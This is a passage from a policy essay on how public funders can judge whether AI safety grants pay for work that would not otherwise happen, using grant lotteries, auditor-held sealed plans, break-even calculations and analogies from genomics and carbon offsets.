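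AI safety is a harder case because its questions are more open-ended and two teams seldom produce exactly the same thing. Developers also keep much of their work secret. A funder could ask them to give an auditor a dated list of their current projects, and the auditor would tell the experts only whether an equivalent project was under way. The auditor should hold the full list, because otherwise a company could submit many vague ideas and later reveal only the one that matched.

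If researchers know that a funder rewards being first, they may rush. Hill and Stein found that teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their findings two months sooner and produced significantly lower-quality work, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). A safety funder should therefore not tie future grants to the length of a team's lead.

AI-assisted research makes the gaps in the log harder to interpret. If agents can repeat a project in days, a developer may publish an equivalent soon after the original just because repeating it takes so little work. A lead of 18 months on one grant would also poorly predict the lead on the next. A funder could test whether agents can reach a funded result on their own by giving them the original problem, without the result, and a fixed amount of compute. The agents would have to use a model trained before the result was published. If they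 solved the problem, the result was within easy reach, although someone would still have had to ask the question. If they failed, a developer's stronger internal models might still have succeeded.

### Costs and blind spots

Stafford and colleagues estimate that publicly funded UK health trials probably cost about £3,000 per participant on average. The table uses that figure for each team in a grant lottery. The other costs are rough guesses for planning, and none includes the awards.

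| Design | Rough cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Grant lottery with 80 teams | £240,000 | The effect on proposals outside the draw, or whether others would have produced the results |
| Random queue of 60 teams | £75,000 | Effects that take longer than the wait |
| Sealed plans from six companies | £300,000 a year | Whether the commitment or another event changed a plan, unless other records show it |
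| Reverse auction | £50,000 | Whether a winner would have done the work for nothing |
| Log of 50 results for three years | £180,000 | Work that developers never disclose, even to an auditor |

Governments already pay for some research of this kind. RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* described a £6 million round of grants, planned for February 2026, to study how to support research more effectively.

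### When there are only six companies

These methods work for dozens of research teams but not for a handful of frontier developers. Suppose a government chose three of six developers at random to receive support. There are 20 possible groups of three, so even if the support did nothing, the chosen companies would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the three that improved most. Even the clearest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

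Smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between companies. If growth in safety staff typically varies by 30 percentage points from one company to another, this comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 69 points or more. Counting hundreds of tests or employees at each company would not help much, because one new chief executive or lawsuit can affect them all.

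Stafford and colleagues suggest qualitative comparative analysis for samples of about eight to 200 cases. The method uses logic rather than averages to find which combinations of conditions occur with an outcome, such as a public promise together with a legal deadline. Six companies are too few for this. An evaluator could get more cases by treating each company's promises as separate cases, but promises made by the same managers are not independent.

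That leaves detailed evidence about individual decisions. Suppose that, shortly after a serious accident, a developer receives public money to give outside researchers access to its models. The evaluator can work out in advance what the records should contain if the funding led the developer to grant access, and what they should contain if the accident did.

| Evidence | If the company had already planned it | If the grant caused it | If the accident caused it |
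|---|---|---|---|
| Last budget before the accident and the grant talks | Includes the access programme | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Minutes of the meeting that approved it | Date from before both events | Make approval depend on the grant | Discuss the accident and approve it with or without the grant |
| First contracts and job advertisements | Appear before both events | Follow the award | Follow the accident, even if the award is delayed |

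No single document is conclusive. Managers may leave a planned project out of a budget because they expect to pay for it from a reserve, and minutes rarely record everything that persuaded a board. Interviews can fill some of these gaps, as they did in the Manchester voucher trial. An evaluator should speak separately to the managers who proposed the project, those who opposed it and former employees, and ask what they remember before showing them the records. The auditor, not the company, should choose which minutes to read.

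This kind of evidence can rule out some explanations and support a judgement such as "probably caused by the grant", but it can't give a reliable percentage for the industry.

### An illustrative programme with 200 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented. A government has £12 million for 60 two-year safety grants of £200,000 each. Before inviting applications, it publishes its main outcome, which is whether a team has run the central experiment in its proposal and published the result within 30 months of the award. It also sets a rule for judging the programme. It values a new result at £1 million if it appears at least a year before any independent equivalent, so the £8 million it plans to allocate by lottery must produce at least eight such results to break even. If the best estimate is eight or more but the lower end of the range is below eight, the government will fund a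 second round and repeat the test.

The programme attracts 200 applicants, who submit budgets and agree to follow-up. The panel accepts 20 outright and rejects 100. An outside body draws lots among the remaining 80, and 40 win. Thirty months later, assessors who don't know which teams won check what each has done.

| | 40 lottery winners | 40 lottery losers |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the experiment and published | 34 | 14 |
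| Did not | 6 | 22 |
| Could not be traced | 0 | 4 |
| Average staff time spent on AI safety, among traced teams | 30 months | 21 months |

The evaluation plan counts untraced losers as having finished, so that missing data cannot make the programme look more effective than it was. On that basis, 85% of winners and 45% of losers completed their projects. The gap of 40 percentage points means that the lottery grants led to about 16 extra completed projects, while about 18 others would have been completed anyway. Allowing for chance, the number of extra projects could plausibly be from 8 to 24.

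The grants look less effective when measured by staff time. Each grant paid for 24 months of work, but winners spent only nine months more on AI safety than losers did. Much of the money therefore changed which safety projects the teams worked on without increasing the amount of safety work they did.

The experts then follow the 34 published results for another year. They find independent equivalents for ten, four of them only in plans that developers had lodged with an auditor. The other 24, or 71%, had at least a year's lead. If the same share applies to the 16 extra projects, about 11 of them were at least a year ahead of anyone else. But nobody knows which of the 34 results came from the extra projects, so the true number could be anywhere from six, if all ten results with equivalents did, to 16, if none did.

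The best estimate of 11 is above the break-even point of eight, but the lower end of the range is below it. Under the published rule, the government funds a second round and runs the lottery again. If that round is the same size, combining the two rounds would narrow the margin of error on the 40-point gap from about 19 points to 13.

The lottery provides no evidence about the 20 teams that the panel accepted outright, so the evaluators examine those teams' dated records. Nine of the teams held written offers from other funders before the award. In the next round, the government asks applicants with such offers to use that money first, and adds the freed grants to the lottery.

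## When is it right to fund safety work that might have happened anyway?

A funder that asks grant winners to use their other offers first makes additionality a condition of support. Few public subsidies do this. *The Additionality Double Standard* (2024), by the law professors Salzman and Weisbach, surveyed large US programmes and found that most either ignore additionality or use a rough proxy for it. The tax credit for company research, which cost $22 billion in 2023, covers only spending above a base amount, but officials do not test whether each project needed the subsidy. The main clean energy credits have no filter. A few programmes, such as unemployment and disability benefits, test each case, and critics call the tests intrusive and expensive.

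Salzman and Weisbach conclude that critics hold carbon offsets to a double standard. Their argument is stronger for grants, because paying for an emissions cut that would have happened anyway also lets the offset buyer pollute. But the fact that other programmes pay for things that would have happened anyway doesn't make it acceptable in this one. Tax officials cannot question every claimant, whereas a grant panel already reads every proposal and can easily ask what would happen without the money. The panel still has to decide whether a weak answer should rule a project out.

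### An open copy of a closed result

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put every gene it sequenced in the public domain. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. It sold its data for substantial fees and required companies to negotiate licences for any commercial discoveries. Celera sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, before the public project did. By 2003 the public project had sequenced these genes too, so if we only counted genes sequenced, its work on them would look like pure duplication.

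Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that the second copy mattered. By 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 later publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also looked at whether research on a gene increased once it became public, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer did worse. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, although they lasted two years at most and everyone knew when they would end.

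Her results do not show that Celera's work was useless. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and many observers credit the competition.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) studied agreements from the late 1990s that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. More new researchers entered the field and explored more varied lines of work, and the number of new engineered mice being created did not fall.

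A university's published test is a different product from a developer's in-house version if outsiders can use it and the developer would not soon have released its own. For the test to be open to criticism, other researchers need the code and data to rerun it, as well as the published paper, and the team must be free to report bad results without the developer's approval.

Independence adds value when someone, such as a regulator, would act differently on a finding depending on who produced it. An engineer who needs a bug-finding tool won't much care who wrote it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the tests used to evaluate frontier models the way they fund measurement standards, and should legally protect the testers from the interests of the companies they evaluate.

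The source of the money matters too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on monitoring public information for signs that AI is escaping human control, warns that company money routed through foundations can "recreate the same dependency at one remove". By that standard, the Alignment Project would be a poor funder for an audit of OpenAI, one of its backers, even though OpenAI has no say in choosing projects. Company backing matters much less for a mathematical proof, because readers can check the proof themselves.

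Another reason to support outside teams, according to OpenAI, is that today's dominant methods may not work on much more capable systems, so the field needs "uncorrelated" work. Suppose a developer and a university take unrelated approaches to a problem, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If both used the same method and would succeed or fail together, the chance would stay at 30%. A funder that rejected every team working on a developer's problem would lose this benefit, so it should check for overlap in methods as well as in questions.

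### The value of a year

At the discount rate the UK government normally uses, a one-year delay reduces the value of a benefit by only about 3%. This understates the loss from delay if the harm a method could prevent is growing quickly. Suppose a way of monitoring AI agents could prevent £1 million of harm this year, £2 million next year and £4 million the year after, as companies give agents more responsibility. Having it a year earlier prevents an extra £1 million of harm if it arrives at the start of this year instead of next year, but £4 million if it arrives at the start of the third year instead of the fourth.

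However, AISI points out in explaining its grants that methods for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". If the monitoring method fails on the third year's models, having it at the start of that year is worth nothing.

The timing also depends on how fast capabilities advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models where developers should find extra computing power for safety. When much safety progress needs no dedicated compute, slowing capability research gives that progress more time, while extra safety compute adds relatively little. Conversely, if a subsidy brings a safety method forward by six months but frees resources that bring the next model forward by two, the method gains only four months on the model. A £1 million grant is far too small to speed up a frontier developer's next model in this way, but a large subsidy programme might.

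### What a strict test throws away

Carter and colleagues point out that if a development bank refuses ten projects, each with a 50% chance of being additional, it gives up about five that needed its money. They conclude that the required probability should be below 100%, but they don't say what it should be.

As with the £1 million university grant, a funder can calculate the break-even point, this time from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a grant costs £0.5 million and produces a result worth £2 million if nobody else would have produced it, and nothing if somebody would. Funding a redundant project wastes £0.5 million. Refusing a needed one forgoes £1.5 million, which is the value of the result minus the cost of the grant. If *p* is the probability that the project is needed, the funder breaks even when:

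*p* × 1.5 = (1 − *p*) × 0.5, so *p* = 25%

More generally:

break-even probability = (value of the money elsewhere − value if redundant) ÷ (value if needed − value if redundant)

| Situation | Value of the money elsewhere | Value if redundant | Value if needed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | £0.5m | £0 | £2m | 25% |
| A redundant project still provides an open copy | £0.5m | £0.2m | £2m | 17% |
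| The same, but the funder has better uses for the money | £0.9m | £0.2m | £2m | 39% |
| An open copy, but the recipient's freed money does £0.3m of harm | £0.5m | −£0.1m | £2m | 29% |

Suppose 100 proposals like the one in the basic example arrive, and 40 of them need the money. A strict test passes half of the needed projects and 10% of the others, so the funder supports 20 needed projects and six redundant ones. Rejecting the other 54 redundant projects saves £27 million, but rejecting 20 needed ones forgoes £30 million, so the government would do slightly better to fund all 100.

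If the government has only £13 million, the strict test is far more useful. It selects 26 projects, of which 20 need the money, while a random choice of 26 would include only about ten that do. The Alignment Project was closer to this situation when AISI's chief scientist was appealing for more money.

Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff (2006), in *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations*, described the same trade-off in carbon markets, between "phantom reductions" from projects that would have happened anyway and "lost opportunities" from good projects that a test wrongly rejects. They thought the right balance was a policy choice that no technical test could settle, and that it should change with the market. In their example, 500 million tonnes of phantom reductions could severely undermine a market with demand of about 700 million tonnes, but might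 be acceptable if demand exceeded 5 billion.

Officials could use the break-even calculation to justify almost any project by placing a high enough value on its result. If they value a safety result at £50 million, the threshold in the basic example falls to 1%. They should therefore value competing projects in the same way and compare each one with the best alternative. Grant-makers also have less room for error than development banks. As Carter and colleagues note, a bank that crowds out a private investor usually still makes a profit and can reuse the money, whereas a grant-maker can't recover a wasted grant.

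A strict test can also fail when several public funders apply it separately. If two governments would each pay for a project, each can decide its own money is unnecessary and leave the project to the other. Carter and colleagues argue that evaluators should ignore substitution between development banks and ask what private investors would have done. Safety funders could likewise agree on who will pay, then judge their combined support against what developers and private donors would have done without it.

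### Who ends up paying

If the 60 redundant proposals in the example came from companies, funding them all would give those companies £30 million of taxpayers' money for work they would have paid for themselves. They could spend the savings on capabilities. According to the argument about commercial incentives, they might also cut other safety work that the public results could replace.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the cost of its safety work while others share the benefits. They see this as an argument for more public investment. But they also warn that calling safety a global public good may weaken the accountability of the leading developers, and might even discourage private research if companies have to share their advances while bearing the full cost.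 A grant that pays for publication would address the concern about private research but not the one about accountability.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", or describing advances in capabilities as safety work. They think some safety work is fairly clearly distinct from capabilities work, including incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. Reliability improvements are harder to separate because they also make products better. A funder could use this distinction as a simple proxy for whether developers would have done the work anyway, and ask for stronger evidence when a project would improve a product.

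Safety research can be funded without taxpayers' money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, and says public grants "remain essential". But it also suggests making developers buy insurance from a mutual company that they own together, or from a joint body set up by insurers. The insurer would have a reason to fund research that reduces claims, and developers would pay for it through their premiums. However, research funded by a mutual that developers own would not be independent of them. For audits, it would be better to tax developers and have an independent public body spend the money, since no company could withdraw its funding after a bad result.

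Developers may also be able to supply the resources themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the paper's model, once research takes more than 64%, it is better to take extra safety compute from capability research than from serving customers. Requiring a developer to use its own compute could therefore add to safety work and also slow capabilities, while public compute credits add to safety work without slowing capabilities.

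### A company that waits for a grant

A developer that expects a subsidy may put off work it would otherwise have done, much as some HFC-23 plants made more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. Suppose a safety study costs £2 million and would save the developer £3 million in later repairs. It would normally do the study now. If it waits a year, it loses £0.3 million through extra repairs but has some chance of a grant that covers the full £2 million. Waiting pays if:

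chance of a grant × £2m > £0.3m

The developer will therefore wait if its chance of getting the grant is above 15%. If it gets the grant, taxpayers spend £2 million and the study arrives a year later than it would have without the programme. An evaluator who looked only at the developer's latest plan would find no study in it, and might conclude that the study would not have happened without the grant.

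An additionality condition, which limits funding to work that would not otherwise happen, can give companies more reason to delay safety studies. A company that has already started the study cannot qualify, while a rival that held back can, so the condition penalises the more responsible company. If the government instead paid every company that completed the study, nobody would gain by waiting for a decision, but the government would pay for many studies that would have happened anyway. Requiring the study by law would avoid both problems, provided officials could define it well enough to enforce the rule.

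Small grants probably give frontier developers little reason to wait, because a delayed release could cost them far more than the grant is worth. The risk of delay is greater with large subsidies and negotiated commitments, because a company might postpone a new safety practice to have something to offer the government. If developers filed sealed plans with an auditor every year, the auditor could spot any project that disappeared from a plan shortly after a government announced a subsidy for it.

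### Different purposes, different tests

Whether a funder needs to know what a developer would have done depends on what the funding is for.

| Main purpose | Counterfactual question | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | When would somebody else have finished the work? | Months gained, and the number of models that companies tested or changed in that time |
| Public access | Would a developer have published an equivalent, and when? | Use by outside researchers and other companies |
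| Independence | Would another independent group have done the work? | Freedom from the developer's money and veto, and decisions that relied on the findings |
| State expertise | Would the government have had people with these skills anyway? | Officials' ability to run tests and find errors in developers' reports |

A funder that justifies a grant by saying the work will appear sooner always needs to estimate when it would have appeared otherwise. The test is narrower when the aim is to make results public, because the funder can accept that a developer will do the same research and ask only whether the developer would release the results.

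When a government funds safety work for independence or to build state expertise, a developer's own work is not a substitute, so the developer's plans matter much less. The government could measure expertise directly by giving its staff a test report with planted errors and counting how many they find. It should repeat the exercise regularly, because skilled staff can leave, as some of AISI's did in 2026. Grants to outside researchers will do little to build state expertise unless officials work closely with the researchers.

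A grant to a frontier developer cannot make the work independent of that developer, and it builds state expertise only if officials take part. It can give the public access to the work if the developer has to publish. Otherwise, the main justification for the grant is that the work would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it, so these grants need the strictest counterfactual test.
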